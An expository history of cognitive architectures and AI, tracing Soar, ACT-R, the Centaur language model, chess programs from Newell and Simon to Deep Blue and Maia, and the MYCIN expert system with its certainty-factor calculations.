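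Some extra facts do not slow people down. People who had learned that Marty produced a sour note and that he realised his seam was split were no slower after also learning that he had played damaged bagpipes, which connects the other two facts. Anderson and Lynne Reder suspected that people were only checking whether a sentence fitted the theme. They added false sentences that also fitted the theme, so that this shortcut would fail, and a large fan effect returned. Anderson and Reder were following Newell's advice to find out which method people use, and their test could have shown their explanation to be wrong.

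Anderson later developed ACT* into ACT-R. In *On the limits of spreading activation in ACT-R*, Fisher, Fegley and colleagues write that ACT-R accounts well for the fan effect when concepts have one to four facts, but that researchers know little about what it predicts on a realistic scale, such as the thousands of facts a lawyer knows about the law.

### Soar: learning from being stuck

Around 1980 Newell began work on his own architecture, Soar, with two students, John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom. Soar treats every task as a search through a problem space, an idea he and Simon had used to analyse protocols. GPS had also searched by applying operators, but its programmers had built in means-ends analysis as its method, whereas a Soar program can use whatever method its rules supply.

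*A Gentle Introduction to Soar, an Architecture for Human Cognition* (Lehman, Laird and Rosenbloom, 1996) explains the program with the example of a baseball pitcher choosing between a fast ball and a curve ball. Soar starts each decision by firing all the rules that match, in parallel, until no more match. These rules only make suggestions. One proposes a fast ball, another a curve ball, and a third may rate one pitch above the other. A fixed procedure then weighs the suggestions and selects one operator, in this case a pitch.

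If no rule prefers either pitch, the procedure cannot choose. Soar's makers call this an impasse. Soar responds by setting up a subgoal, with a problem space of its own, to find the missing knowledge. In their example, the batter is left-handed and the day is windy:

1. Soar copies features of the situation into the new problem space, one at a time and in random order.
2. When "left-handed" and "windy" are both there, they match a rule that stands for a memory of an earlier game, in which a fast ball led to a home run, the worst result for a pitcher.
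3. Another rule turns this memory into a preference for the curve ball, which ends the impasse.
4. Soar creates a new rule: if both pitches are possible, the batter is left-handed and the day is windy, prefer the curve ball.

The new rule omits the batter's name and the score, because neither helped produce the result. When such a situation arises again, the rule fires at once and there is no impasse. Soar's makers call the new rule a chunk and the learning process chunking. In the same way, a child who has worked out 4 + 2 by counting could form a rule that gives "6" immediately.

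Lehman and colleagues admit that the chunk may be too general, since it rules out fast balls on every windy day on the basis of one home run. But they did not need to write a separate learning procedure for baseball, because Soar learns by chunking in every task, whenever it resolves an impasse.

### The power law of practice

Psychologists already had a regularity that chunking might explain. As people practise a task, the time they need tends to fall according to the formula

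T = aN^(−b)

where T is the time per attempt, N is the number of attempts so far, a is the time for the first attempt and b determines how quickly the person improves. If a is 10 seconds and b is 0.32, every doubling of practice cuts the time by about a fifth:

| Attempt | 1 | 2 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds | 10.0 | 8.0 | 4.8 | 2.3 | 1.1 |

The first ten attempts save this person 5.2 seconds, but the next ninety save only 2.5 and the next nine hundred only 1.2.

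Rosenbloom and Newell (1982), in *Learning by Chunking*, explained the pattern with three assumptions: people process a chunk faster than its parts, they form chunks at a constant average rate, and a large pattern recurs less often than a small one. Rosenbloom and Newell applied these assumptions to an experiment in which people faced ten lights and pressed the buttons matching the lights that were on. There are 2^10 − 1 = 1,023 ways to turn on at least one light. A particular arrangement of two lights comes up about once in 4 trials, of five lights about once in 32, and of all ten about once in 1,000. People therefore use early chunks often and later ones rarely, so improvement slows down.

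Their model, which they built before adding chunking to Soar, dealt with one pattern at a time. They estimated that each trial took 13 cycles plus 31 for each pattern. With five lights on and no chunks, a trial takes 13 + 5 × 31 = 168 cycles. Once a single chunk covers all five lights, it takes 13 + 31 = 44. In a simulation of 72,633 trials, the number of cycles per trial fell along a power-law curve, as people's times had over 76,725 trials.

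The full model was so slow that Rosenbloom and Newell ran it for only nine trials, with five lights. They produced the long curve with a quicker program that estimated the number of cycles. If that program had formed a chunk at every opportunity, it would have mastered the whole task within about 4,000 trials, far sooner than people do, so they let it form a chunk at only one opportunity in a hundred. The theory therefore explains the shape of the curve better than the speed of learning. Newell's warning about averages also applies here, because people sometimes switch to a better method as they practise, and a smooth curve can hide the switch.

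### Unified theories and their critics

Newell argued for a single theory of the mind in lectures at Harvard in 1987 and in *Unified Theories of Cognition* (1990). By then psychologists had many reliable findings and many small theories, which Newell called microtheories, each explaining a few of the findings. Since a single mind produces all the findings, the microtheories have to be compatible, and he saw no way to check this except to build one theory that covers them all. He offered Soar as a candidate. Lehman and colleagues expressed its principle as behaviour = architecture × content, where the architecture is the same for every task and the content is the knowledge a particular task requires.

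The philosopher Patrick Suppes, in *Problem spaces, language and connectionism*, praised the book's "audacity and sweep" but disagreed with its hypothesis that people represent every task as a problem space. Cooper and Shallice (1995), in *Soar and the case for unified theories of cognition*, called Soar an impressive body of research but concluded that its methods were insecure, that its makers had not specified it well enough as a psychological theory, and that it failed when tested closely against data. They thought Newell had neither escaped the difficulties of the grand psychological theories of the 1930s nor solved Frijda's problem of separating a program's psychological claims from its technical details.

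The formula shows why Soar's flexibility is a problem. If the model pitcher throws a fastball where real pitchers throw a curve, the theorist can change the content and keep the architecture, so no single failure has to count against Soar. Soar can also run rules for adding in columns as easily as rules for counting up.

Newell had a reply to this in his 1972 paper, where he wrote that the most fundamental fact about behaviour is that it "is programmable". People can add by either method, so an architecture that could run only one would be false. He argued that researchers should be able to identify the architecture by measuring how much time and memory each method takes over a large and varied set of tasks. He also admired a thesis by Donald Dansereau on how people multiply numbers such as 17 and 638 in their heads. Dansereau measured the time for each elementary step in separate small experiments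 and put those times into his model, which left him little freedom to adjust it afterwards.

This is a good defense of architectures in general, but it only works if the architecture imposes limits. In *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar*, Laird (2022) notes that ACT-R's working memory is a small fixed set of slots, called buffers, while Soar's can hold any amount. Laird acknowledges that Soar's unlimited memory makes it easier to build complex AI programs, but makes those programs less likely to reproduce human reasoning that depends on managing short-term memory. A small short-term memory was one of the few features of the mind that Simon and Newell felt able to infer from all their protocols. Cooper and Shallice's charge is therefore stronger against Soar than it would be against ACT-R.

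### Tutors, pilots and analogies

Researchers also used the two architectures for different purposes. From the 1980s, Anderson and his colleagues built programs that taught algebra, geometry and programming. These tutors contain rules for correct steps and for common mistakes. Given 2(x + 3) = 10, a correct rule produces 2x + 6 = 10, while a faulty one multiplies only the first term and produces 2x + 3 = 10. If the student writes the second equation, the tutor can identify the mistake and explain it. A program that found x = 2 by a quick method unlike the students' could not do this. A tutoring program has to reason as students do to work well, so the aims of simulating thought and building a capable program coincide.

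Soar's best-known application was TacAir-Soar, a program that flew simulated military aircraft. In 1997 it controlled American planes in a 48-hour exercise that the armed forces ran on computers. The simulated pilots had to behave plausibly enough for training, but they didn't have to match a real pilot's thoughts step by step. Laird (2022) writes in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* that Soar research has focused mainly on AI agents, including robots and characters in computer games, although some researchers still use it to model people in detail.

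Another simulation of human thought has lasted about as long. The psychologist Dedre Gentner proposed in 1983 that people understand an analogy by matching relations rather than objects. Gentner and Forbus (2025), in *The Structure-Mapping Engine*, describe the program that has embodied her theory since 1986. Given a comparison between flowing water and flowing heat, it works in three stages:

1. It matches every pair of identical relations, however inconsistent the result. "Greater pressure" and "greater diameter" in the water system both match "greater temperature" in the heat system.
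2. It groups the matches into consistent clusters, in which each item has only one partner, and gives the highest scores to clusters that hang together through a relation such as cause. Pressure beats diameter, because the pressure difference makes the water flow.
3. It merges the best clusters and carries over what is missing. Since a difference in pressure causes water to flow, it infers that a difference in temperature causes heat to flow.

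The program first matches the two sides of a comparison and only then draws conclusions from one to the other. People seem to do the same. When they had to respond within half a second, people rated sentences like "Some salesmen are bulldozers" no more comprehensible than nonsensical reversals like "Some bulldozers are salesmen." They rejected scrambled sentences at that speed, so they were not just guessing. With 1.6 seconds, they strongly preferred the sensible direction. Gentner and Forbus created the theory and the program, so they are not neutral judges, but these results are evidence about the order of the steps, which a correct answer alone could not provide. The program also has practical uses, such as in software that geoscience teachers use to compare a student's sketch with their own and give advice on the differences.

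In 2017 Laird, Rosenbloom and Christian Lebiere, who works on ACT-R, described what their architectures had in common. Their Common Model of Cognition has five parts: perception, movement, working memory, a memory for skills and a memory for facts. The parts run at the same time, but the memory for skills selects only one action in each cycle of about 50 milliseconds. Planning and language arise from long sequences of cycles, not from separate parts. This agreement is weaker evidence for the model than it seems, because ACT-R and Soar both descend from the production systems of the early 1970s.

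*Representational Issues in the Debate on the Standard Model of the Mind* (2018) identifies two weaknesses in how Soar handles knowledge. Soar's developers have not specified how a person's idea of a typical bird, for example, interacts with conflicting knowledge about birds. Soar programs also have no general knowledge, only what someone supplies for the task.

### Centaur

Large language models, neural networks that learn to predict the next piece of a text, have a great deal of general knowledge. Marcel Binz and his colleagues used one to revive the aim of a single model for all tasks, and published the result in *Nature* in 2025. They started with Llama 3.1, a model from Meta with 70 billion adjustable numbers, and trained it further on Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychology experiments rewritten in plain English. Each record contains the instructions, what the participant saw and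 what the participant chose. The collection includes more than 10 million choices by more than 60,000 people. The training raised the probability that the resulting model, named Centaur, assigned to the choices people had actually made.

Centaur predicted the choices of people whose records it had not seen. In nearly every experiment, it did so better than the models psychologists had designed for that task. It also did well when Binz and his colleagues changed a task's story or structure, or gave Centaur some new kinds of problem.

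In 1972, Newell asked for a single system that takes the instructions for each experiment and then does the task. Centaur fits this description better than Soar does, because nobody has to write rules for each new experiment. But Newell wanted such a system so that psychologists could find out which method a person was using. Psychologists might use Centaur to predict that a certain child usually answers 85 to 47 + 38 and sometimes 84, and still not know whether the child counts.

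*Not Even Wrong* (2025) makes this the main objection. It calls Centaur a step towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition, since Binz and his colleagues do not propose any mechanisms of thought. It adds that the same method could model any kind of behaviour, including behaviour that no human produced. That generality does not by itself count against the trained Centaur. Physicists can also write differential equations for almost anything, and that is no objection to the equation for a particular circuit. The trained Centaur makes definite predictions about people, and they can turn out wrong. But a psychologist could not learn from a wrong prediction which idea about the mind to give up.

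*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that comparing outputs alone would not distinguish a system that thinks from one that does not. According to the paper, Centaur's defenders assume that anything that performs the same function as a mind works like one, and they need to argue for this. It also denies that a neural network's resemblance to the brain justifies the assumption, because today's networks differ fundamentally from brains. This is the old objection that similar function does not imply similar process. It is stronger now than in 1958, when Newell, Shaw and Simon could at least say that no rival program found proofs in reasonable time. Centaur has rivals for every task, and many of them do specify the steps.

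The best defence of Centaur is the more modest claim that it can help psychologists improve their theories. Binz and his colleagues looked for choices that Centaur predicted correctly but a simple, readable model of decision-making did not. They used those choices to revise the simple model until it predicted about as well as Centaur. Here the readable model is the theory, and psychologists use Centaur to measure how much of people's behaviour the theory has still to explain.

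In 2026 *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* argued more broadly that AI has a history of "conflating artifacts for theories of cognition" and psychology one of weak theory. It recommended that the two fields keep working together, for instance by studying what computational models of cognition can and cannot do. The complaint about artefacts applies less to Soar than to Centaur, because Laird states which parts of Soar belong to the theory, and nobody has yet done the same for Centaur's 70 billion parameters. Laird includes the symbol structures and the decision cycle in the theory, for example, but not the programming language, which just "happens to be" C and C++.

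## Chess: from modelling masters to Deep Blue

In 1972, Newell suggested that psychologists concentrate on a single complex task, such as chess. He and Simon had already spent more than a decade trying to reproduce the way people play it, while other programmers only wanted their programs to win. Because both groups worked on the same game, chess shows how the field's aims changed even though the task did not.

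### How much masters search

In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot gave chess positions to players ranging from good club members to grandmasters, and recorded what they said while they chose a move. He found no large difference between stronger and weaker players in how many moves they considered or how far ahead they looked. In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) summarised his finding that masters consider about as many possibilities as weaker players, perhaps fewer, but better ones. Weaker players spend much of their time working out the consequences of bad moves.

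This does not extend to beginners. Newell and Simon (1964), in *An Example of Human Chess Play*, pointed out that even de Groot's weakest players were good enough for local tournaments in Amsterdam. They also knew of no evidence that a player considers more than 100 positions in an analysis of up to fifteen minutes, and thought that positions the player considered but did not mention could at most double that number.

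Their own subject, a member of a college chess club, talked for nearly 17 minutes about a position from one of de Groot's games and considered 64 positions, about four a minute. He started again from the position on the board 23 times but tried only eight different first moves. He usually followed a line he had already examined, then extended it or branched off at a new point. De Groot called this habit progressive deepening. The student chose the winning move, as four of de Groot's five grandmasters had, although he missed several features that made it win.

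### A program with goals

Newell and Simon estimated that a chess player has about 30 legal moves at each turn and that a game lasts about 40 moves on each side. That gives 30^80, or roughly 10^118, possible games. Even looking ahead four half-moves (two turns for each side) means examining 30^4 = 810,000 positions. An early program from the Los Alamos laboratory searched to that depth on a smaller board.

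Newell, Shaw and Simon's program of 1958, NSS, examined far fewer positions. AI Magazine's *In Pursuit of Mind* (1992) distinguishes it from the other chess programs of the time by its aim of simulating human players. It chose a move in four steps:

1. It listed the goals that mattered in the position, such as keeping material level or controlling the centre.
2. For each goal, a separate routine proposed moves that would serve it, for example by defending an attacked piece.
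3. It followed each proposal through the likely replies to a quiet position, and judged that position by the same goals.
4. It played the first move that was good enough, without looking for the best one.

NSS played badly and, according to Dr. Dobb's, needed more than an hour for each move. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a wider attack on the field, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus reported that NSS had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves in October 1960. He compared this loss with Simon's 1957 prediction that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years.

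A program that plays chess weakly can still be a good model of a weak human player, but in 1964 Newell and Simon admitted that the likeness was limited here too. People usually judge a position by a single advantage, such as an open file for a rook, whereas most programs added up many factors. People also stop from time to time to redefine the problem, and the programs had no equivalent.

Simon had more success with a program that looked only for forced checkmates. It found one eight moves deep after examining just 52 branches, because it first tried the moves that left the opponent the fewest replies. Dreyfus objected that the program considered only attacks made up of continual checks, which leave few legal replies anyway. He was right that the program's success gave no reason to expect similar rules to work in an ordinary middle game.

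### Five seconds at the board

De Groot found that he could separate strong players from weak ones by showing them a position for a few seconds and asking them to rebuild it from memory. Chase and Simon repeated the test with a master, a Class A player (a strong amateur) and a beginner, showing each the board for five seconds.

| Type of position | Pieces on the board | Master | Class A player | Beginner |
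|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle game | 24–26 | about 16 correct | about 8 | about 4 |
| Endgame | 12–15 | about 8 correct | about 7 | about 4 |

When Chase and Simon scattered the same pieces at random, all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions, and the master's advantage disappeared. This showed that he did not just have a better memory in general. He did not depend on remembering particular games either. In a further test with nine positions from master games, he placed 83% of the pieces correctly in the four he recognised and 79% in the five he did not.

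Chase and Simon proposed that the master remembered the pieces in chunks. To identify the chunks without relying on the recall scores, they timed the players as they placed the pieces and treated a pause of more than two seconds as a boundary. In a second task, the players copied a board that stayed in view, and a glance back at it marked the boundary instead. In both tasks, pieces within a chunk often defended each other, stood on adjacent squares or had the same colour. The frequencies of these relations were similar in the two tasks, with a correlation of 0.89.

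If everyone's short-term memory holds the same number of chunks, the master should have recalled larger chunks than the other players, but not more of them. His first chunks in the middle game were larger, at 3.8 pieces against 2.6 for the Class A player and 2.4 for the beginner. Contrary to this prediction, however, he also recalled more chunks per position, 7.7 against 5.7 and 5.3. Chase and Simon suggested that he might organise chunks into larger structures, or work out some pieces from his general knowledge of such positions. Gobet, who developed the program CHREST, later took up the idea of larger structures.

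Over three-quarters of the master's chunks belonged to three common types, including chains of pawns and the pieces around a castled king, but each type has many variants. The usual estimate is that a master knows about 50,000 chunks. The psychologist Dennis Holding thought this too high, because a pattern might count as the same chunk wherever it stood on the board. *Recall of Random and Distorted Chess Positions*, by Fernand Gobet and Simon, tested this with mirror images of real positions. Players recalled these less well than unaltered ones, which suggests that a chunk includes its location. The result supports the idea that masters know many chunks, though not 50,000 specifically.

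Stronger players recall random positions slightly better than weaker ones, contrary to the result that entered the textbooks. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, reviewed 13 comparisons and found that the strongest group recalled more than the weakest in 12. The exception was Chase and Simon's own experiment, which had only one player at each level. On the Elo scale used to rate chess players, someone 400 points ahead of an opponent can expect to score about ten points out of eleven. Players 400 points stronger recall about five more pieces from a real position but only about one more from a random position.

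This correction helps Simon's theory. A master who knows tens of thousands of patterns should find a few of them by chance on a random board, and a program that had learned chunks from real games also recalled random positions better as it learned more chunks. But masters also know the board itself better, which may contribute to the difference. For example, they are quicker to say whether a named square is black or white.

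### Zeroing in and counting out

Dreyfus based his main argument on a transcript, published by Simon, of a chess player thinking aloud. The player began, "I notice that one of his pieces is not defended", and then worked through what he could do about it. Dreyfus called noticing the piece "zeroing in" and working through the options "counting out". He agreed that a computer could count out. He thought players zero in through a vague awareness of the whole board, in which cues at the edge of attention make one area look promising or dangerous.

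He gave two reasons for thinking that zeroing in was not just more counting out. First, he argued that players consider fewer than 100 positions, too few to have found the undefended rook by checking every piece and its possible defenders. Second, he argued that unconscious checking could not explain it either. If unconscious counting is fast and accurate, it should continue until it finds the best move. If it is inaccurate, it is hard to see what a player gains by switching to a slow, conscious version of the same process.

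The argument from numbers fails because a position counts towards Newell and Simon's 100 only if the player imagines making a move, and a player can see that a rook has no defender without imagining a move. Dreyfus's argument about switching is better. It shows that the process that directs a player's attention is probably different from the conscious search that follows.

Dreyfus made a similar case against GPS. He doubted that the student in the logic experiment had silently gone through the two forms of rule 8 in turn, and thought it more likely that the student saw the expression as symmetrical and dealt with both at once. He thought the student's decision to go back and correct an earlier step was as damaging to the theory as the irregular motions of the planets had been to Ptolemy's astronomy. Newell and Simon proposed to give GPS some hindsight. Dreyfus replied that a program that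 rechecked every past step would soon be overwhelmed, so the student must have had some way of knowing which step to check. He had found a real gap in the theory, but had not shown that no program could fill it.

### Simon's answer

Chase and Simon accepted much of what Dreyfus described. They wrote that it is "no mistake of language" for a master to say that he sees the right move, but they explained this seeing by chunks. Over years of practice, a player learns many patterns and the moves that go with them. For instance, a certain arrangement of pawns in front of a king may suggest sacrificing a bishop. The pattern works like the condition of a production rule, and the move like its action. This also answers Dreyfus's question about switching. Recognition quickly suggests a move that is often good in such positions, and the player then has to search to check whether it is good in this one.

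In the 1980s Dreyfus and his brother Stuart objected that a position contains several chunks, which will suggest several moves, and that Simon had not explained how a player chooses between them. They held that a master stores the position as an "unanalyzable whole". In *Expertise and Intuition*, Gobet and Chassy compared the two theories with the results of later experiments and criticised both sides, although Gobet had worked with Simon and favours a theory developed from his.

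The evidence supports what Dreyfus and Simon agreed on. In one experiment, a grandmaster solved nearly half of a set of chess problems within ten seconds, while a weak club player solved fewer than 5%. Players' results at about five seconds a move account for 81% of the variation in their ratings at normal speed, so most of the difference between strong and weak players remains when they have almost no time to search.

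Deliberate search still contributes to chess skill. Players choose worse moves when a second task occupies their attention, and even grandmasters play worse with less time. Gobet and Chassy cite this as evidence against the Dreyfus brothers' claim that in routine situations "experts don't solve problems and don't make decisions". In 1965, Hubert Dreyfus regarded counting out alternatives as an ordinary part of chess, so the evidence does not contradict his earlier position.

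Simon has the better case on the mechanism. Chase and Simon's players put down a few related pieces, paused, and put down a few more, which is hard to explain if they remembered each position as a whole without parts. Dreyfus never supplied a mechanism that satisfied him. He and his brother considered holograms and then neural networks, and gave up both. But Chase and Simon measured how well people remember positions, not how they choose moves, and the Dreyfus brothers' question about how a player selects one move from several is fair.

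### Looking at everything

Dreyfus also thought chess programs had stalled because only a sense of the whole position could keep the number of possibilities under control. This turned out to be false, though NSS contributed little to disproving it.

McCarthy (1997), in *AI as Sport*, explained that the early programs that imitated human selectivity sometimes discarded good moves before looking at them. If a program's rules keep the best move in 95 positions out of 100, the chance that they never discard it in a 40-move game is 0.95^40, or about 13%, and one oversight can lose the game. Masters can play well while looking at few moves because the patterns they have learned are so good. Programmers in the 1960s had no comparable store of patterns to give a machine.

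Around 1970 David Slate and Larry Atkin of Northwestern University, among others, stopped making their programs select plausible moves and had them examine every legal move to a certain depth. Alpha-beta pruning, which NSS had also used, made this practical. For example, a program might have found a move that keeps material level, then discover that a second move would let the opponent win its queen. It can drop the second move without checking the opponent's other replies, since they cannot make that move any better for the program. Unlike a rule about which moves look plausible, alpha-beta never changes the final choice. With 40 moves in each position, a search six half-moves deep would have to judge 40^6, or about 4 billion, final positions. If the program happens to try the best moves first, alpha-beta reduces this to about 128,000.

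From then on, a faster machine could look further ahead and usually played better.

| Program | Period | Positions examined per second |
|---|---|---|
| Chess 4.5 (Slate and Atkin) | mid-1970s | up to a few thousand |
| Belle (Bell Laboratories) | early 1980s | about 160,000 |
| Hitech (Carnegie-Mellon) | mid-1980s | about 175,000 |
| Deep Blue (IBM) | 1997 | about 200 million |

In the best case for alpha-beta, each further half-move multiplies the work by about six. Deep Blue was about 1,250 times as fast as Belle, and that speed alone would have let it search nearly four half-moves deeper.

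Hitech played quite differently from a human master, but it had connections with the psychology of chess. In the 1950s Newell had noticed that only 4,000 to 5,000 different moves can occur in the game. Twenty years later, a chance conversation about this led to hardware that stored all of them and tested them in parallel, and this became Hitech's move generator. Hans Berliner, who built Hitech, was the master whose memory Chase and Simon had studied. In 1973 they thanked him for his "masterful performance as a subject".

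Garry Kasparov, the world champion, easily beat Deep Blue's predecessor in two games in 1989 (Schaeffer and Plaat, *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, 1997). He beat Deep Blue in a six-game match in 1996. Deep Blue won the rematch on 11 May 1997 (Hoekenga, *Mind over Machine*, 2007), forty years after Simon had predicted that a computer would be champion within ten. Deep Blue used 512 specialised chess chips, according to Tech Monitor, which said Kasparov considered about two moves a second. Deep Blue could have examined about 200 billion positions in the 17 minutes that Newell and Simon's student spent on 64.

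Deep Blue was clearly not a theory of how humans play chess. Newell and Simon had written in 1964 that programs searching even thousands of positions were "almost certainly proceeding quite differently from humans". But Deep Blue did refute Dreyfus's belief that a machine needs a sense of the whole board to play well. Later programs did not need special hardware. In 2006 Deep Fritz, running on a standard PC, beat the world champion Vladimir Kramnik 4–2, and Kasparov has since written that a phone app can be stronger than Deep Blue.

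### Racing fruit flies

McCarthy, whose own work had never depended on imitating people, was disappointed by what computer chess had become. The Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod had called chess the Drosophila of AI, after the fruit fly that geneticists study because it breeds quickly. McCarthy complained that chess programmers were like geneticists who bred flies to race. Such geneticists would have learned some science, "but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies".

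This complaint predates Kasparov's defeat. McCarthy (1989) wrote in a draft paper that chess programming had taken on the characteristics "of a sport and of a business". That year he also noted that a machine had beaten its first grandmaster by doing millions of times as much computation as the grandmaster did.

His review of 1997 listed three abilities that programs would need for problems harder than chess:

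- People select a few promising moves. Tournament programs had largely stopped doing so, although McCarthy heard that Deep Blue did some selecting deep in its search.
- People who have found a move bad in one position will usually dismiss it in a similar one. An early Soviet program did this too, but later programs rejected the same moves millions of times over.
- People divide a position into parts, such as the two sides of the board, and then consider how the parts affect each other. McCarthy imagined chess on a board 32 squares wide, where he thought people would play almost as well as usual and programs could not search deeply.

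He wanted tournaments to severely limit computation, perhaps to one second a move on a standard machine, so that programmers could win only by having better ideas.

The builders of tournament programs aimed to win. Winning gave them a clear measure of progress that did not depend on how anyone interpreted a protocol. The computer scientist Drew McDermott defended judging a machine by its results. After the 1996 match, he had told his students that computers would need many more years to challenge the best players. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, McDermott (1997) answered critics who called the machine's search blind. He argued that any real explanation of intelligence must break it down into steps that are not intelligent, just as the activity of a single nerve cell is not. If masters work by comparing a position with 10,000 others they have studied, a computer that did the same would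 look just as blind. He compared denying that Deep Blue thinks about chess because it does so differently from people to denying that an aeroplane flies because it does not flap its wings. He still called it only a "little bit" intelligent, since it could only play chess.

McDermott successfully answers those who thought that mere search could not count as intelligent, but not McCarthy, who complained that the winning method taught researchers little they could use elsewhere. McCarthy's test case was Go, which has up to 361 moves in a position, too many to examine them all, and which programs played poorly in 1997. McCarthy was right that strong Go programs would have to be selective, but the selectivity came from neural networks, which learned what moves deserve attention by training on enormous numbers of games. A later program of this kind, AlphaZero, trained by playing against itself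 and became stronger than any human at chess as well.

### Predicting the human move

Some programmers have returned to modelling human play. Maia, which appeared in 2020, has a neural network much like AlphaZero's, but it was trained on games between people on the website Lichess to predict what a player of a given rating will do. It does not search ahead. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024), a paper on teams of people and chess programs, reports that Maia predicts the move correctly over 50% of the time, when a player has more than 30 moves to choose from on average. Maia also shows some human biases. It favours captures and checks more than the strong program Leela does, and neglects moves at the sides of the board, but it does not share people's supposed reluctance to retreat.

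A network can predict over half of human moves without searching, which fits the view that chess players rely heavily on recognition. The evidence is limited, because people may find a move by searching and the network may then learn to predict the result of their search. It also does not show whether players recognise chunks or rely on a sense of the whole board.

The newest version, Maia-3, comes from *Chessformer* (2026). It was trained on games from January 2023 to July 2025 and tested mainly on 884,049 positions from earlier games. The test excludes each game's first ten moves, which a program can easily memorise, and positions after a player has fallen below 30 seconds on the clock. *Matilda* (2026) calls Maia-3 the most accurate predictor of human moves so far. It aims to model how strong players and particular individuals differ from the average at their level, which Maia-3 leaves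 out. Retraining an earlier Maia on one person's games improved its accuracy by four or five percentage points, but only when there were at least 5,000 games. With about 1,000, the general version often did better.

Like Anderson's algebra tutors, these programs are useful in teaching. *UniMaia* (2026) describes a version that users can steer with written instructions. But researchers judge them mostly by the share of moves the programs correctly predict, and *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) objects that this doesn't measure how much human choices vary. Suppose 60% of players capture a knight in some position and 40% retreat. A program that gives capturing a probability of 60% and one that gives it 99% both rank it as the most likely move, so they get the same score, although only the first describes the players correctly.

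Even if Maia predicted moves more accurately, it would not be a theory of how people choose them. *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (2025) notes that Maia does not explicitly model the thinking behind a move, and reports a 25% improvement in prediction from a method that represents players' behaviour more directly. Maia-3 does produce a map of how much each square matters to its prediction, which *Matilda* treats as a sign of where a player's attention is focused. Psychologists could test this by comparing the map with records of players' eye movements, which Simon and others were already studying in the 1960s.

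## Medical diagnosis: from modelling doctors to collecting their rules

Chess programmers could make up for a lack of chess knowledge with fast search, because the rules determine exactly which positions can follow from any other. A doctor with a feverish patient has no rules that determine exactly what can happen next. During the 1970s, researchers at Stanford University built programs that gave specialist advice using rules they had collected from experts, and these programs came to be called expert systems. Edward Feigenbaum, who had written EPAM as a theory of human memory, became their best-known advocate.

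### The knowledge claim

In *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, Feigenbaum (1977) divided AI researchers into those who wanted to build intelligent machines and those doing what Newell called "theoretical psychology". He now wrote for the first group, which he described as by far the larger.

Feigenbaum's main claim was that a program's power to solve problems comes primarily from the specialist knowledge it contains, and "only very secondarily" from the generality and power of its inference method. GPS had instead been an attempt at a general method that would work in any subject. Feigenbaum thought general problem solvers were too weak for difficult work, and that the same was true of people. A chess master, for example, is unlikely to be an expert in algebra as well.

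He drew much of his evidence from DENDRAL, a program that he, Bruce Buchanan and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg had begun in 1965. It worked out a molecule's structure from the fragments that a mass spectrometer breaks the molecule into. DENDRAL rivalled expert chemists only on the few families of molecules for which chemists had supplied specialist knowledge. In one problem, its rules about mass spectrometry left more than 1.25 million possible structures. When the team added simple rules about data from a second kind of instrument, only the correct structure remained.

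This example shows how much work a little extra knowledge can save, but DENDRAL also relied on its method, an algorithm that could generate every legal structure without repeating any.

The claim changed what researchers wanted from experts. Newell and Simon had recorded people thinking aloud to find out which step followed which. Feigenbaum's "knowledge engineer" also worked through cases with an expert, but to find facts and rules of thumb to put into a program. Feigenbaum thought that much of this knowledge was private, because an expert "knows more than he is aware of knowing". The engineer could take the order of the steps from any available inference method. Feigenbaum's group wrote its knowledge as condition-action rules, but he said that these had only a historical connection with Newell and Simon's production rules.

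### How MYCIN reached a diagnosis

MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and his colleagues at Stanford began in 1972, advised doctors on serious bacterial infections. Doctors treating these infections often have to choose a drug before the laboratory has identified the organism. *Details of the Consultation System* (Shortliffe, 1976) described a version with 200 rules, and by 1978 MYCIN had almost 500.

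Under one rule, if laboratory tests show that the organism is Gram-negative (judged by its reaction to a dye called the Gram stain), is rod-shaped and grows in air, there is strong evidence (0.8) that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes *E. coli*.

MYCIN used its rules by backward chaining, which means starting from the decision and looking for whatever would settle it. The Logic Theorist had worked backwards from a theorem in much the same way. When a doctor suspected an infection, a consultation could begin like this:

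1. The top rule recommends treatment if the patient has an organism that requires it, so MYCIN has to find out whether there is one.
2. A second rule states that an organism requires treatment if it is causing significant disease.
3. A third rule states that an organism is probably significant if it came from a part of the body that is normally sterile.
4. No rule can work out where the sample came from, so MYCIN asks the doctor.

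MYCIN then tried to identify the organism in the same way. A doctor could type WHY in response to a question, and MYCIN would display the rule that needed the answer.

Since medical evidence is seldom conclusive, MYCIN attached a certainty factor to each conclusion, from −1 (definitely false) to 1 (definitely true). Suppose the doctor is certain that the organism is Gram-negative (1.0), fairly sure that it is rod-shaped (0.8) and less sure that it grows in air (0.6). MYCIN takes the lowest of the three and multiplies it by the strength of the rule:

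0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48

Now suppose a second rule supports the same conclusion with a strength of 0.5. For two positive factors X and Y, the combined value is X + Y(1 − X):

0.48 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.48) = 0.74

The second rule closes half of the gap between 0.48 and certainty. If a third rule then counts against the conclusion with a strength of 0.3, MYCIN subtracts and rescales:

(0.74 − 0.3) / (1 − 0.3) = 0.63

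*Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a chapter in the MYCIN team's account of the project, explains that an earlier version of the formula subtracted without rescaling. Eight or nine favourable rules could raise a conclusion to 0.999, and a single contrary rule of 0.8 would then reduce it to 0.199, just under the 0.2 threshold below which MYCIN disregarded a conclusion. The team changed the formula because it sometimes led to wrong conclusions and required the program to store more numbers, reasons that did not come from observing how doctors weigh evidence.

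Patrick Suppes, who later reviewed Newell's case for Soar, sat on Shortliffe's thesis committee. He pressed the team to say whether they were modelling how expert physicians think or how they ought to think. They answered that they were doing neither and wanted a program that made good decisions doctors could understand.

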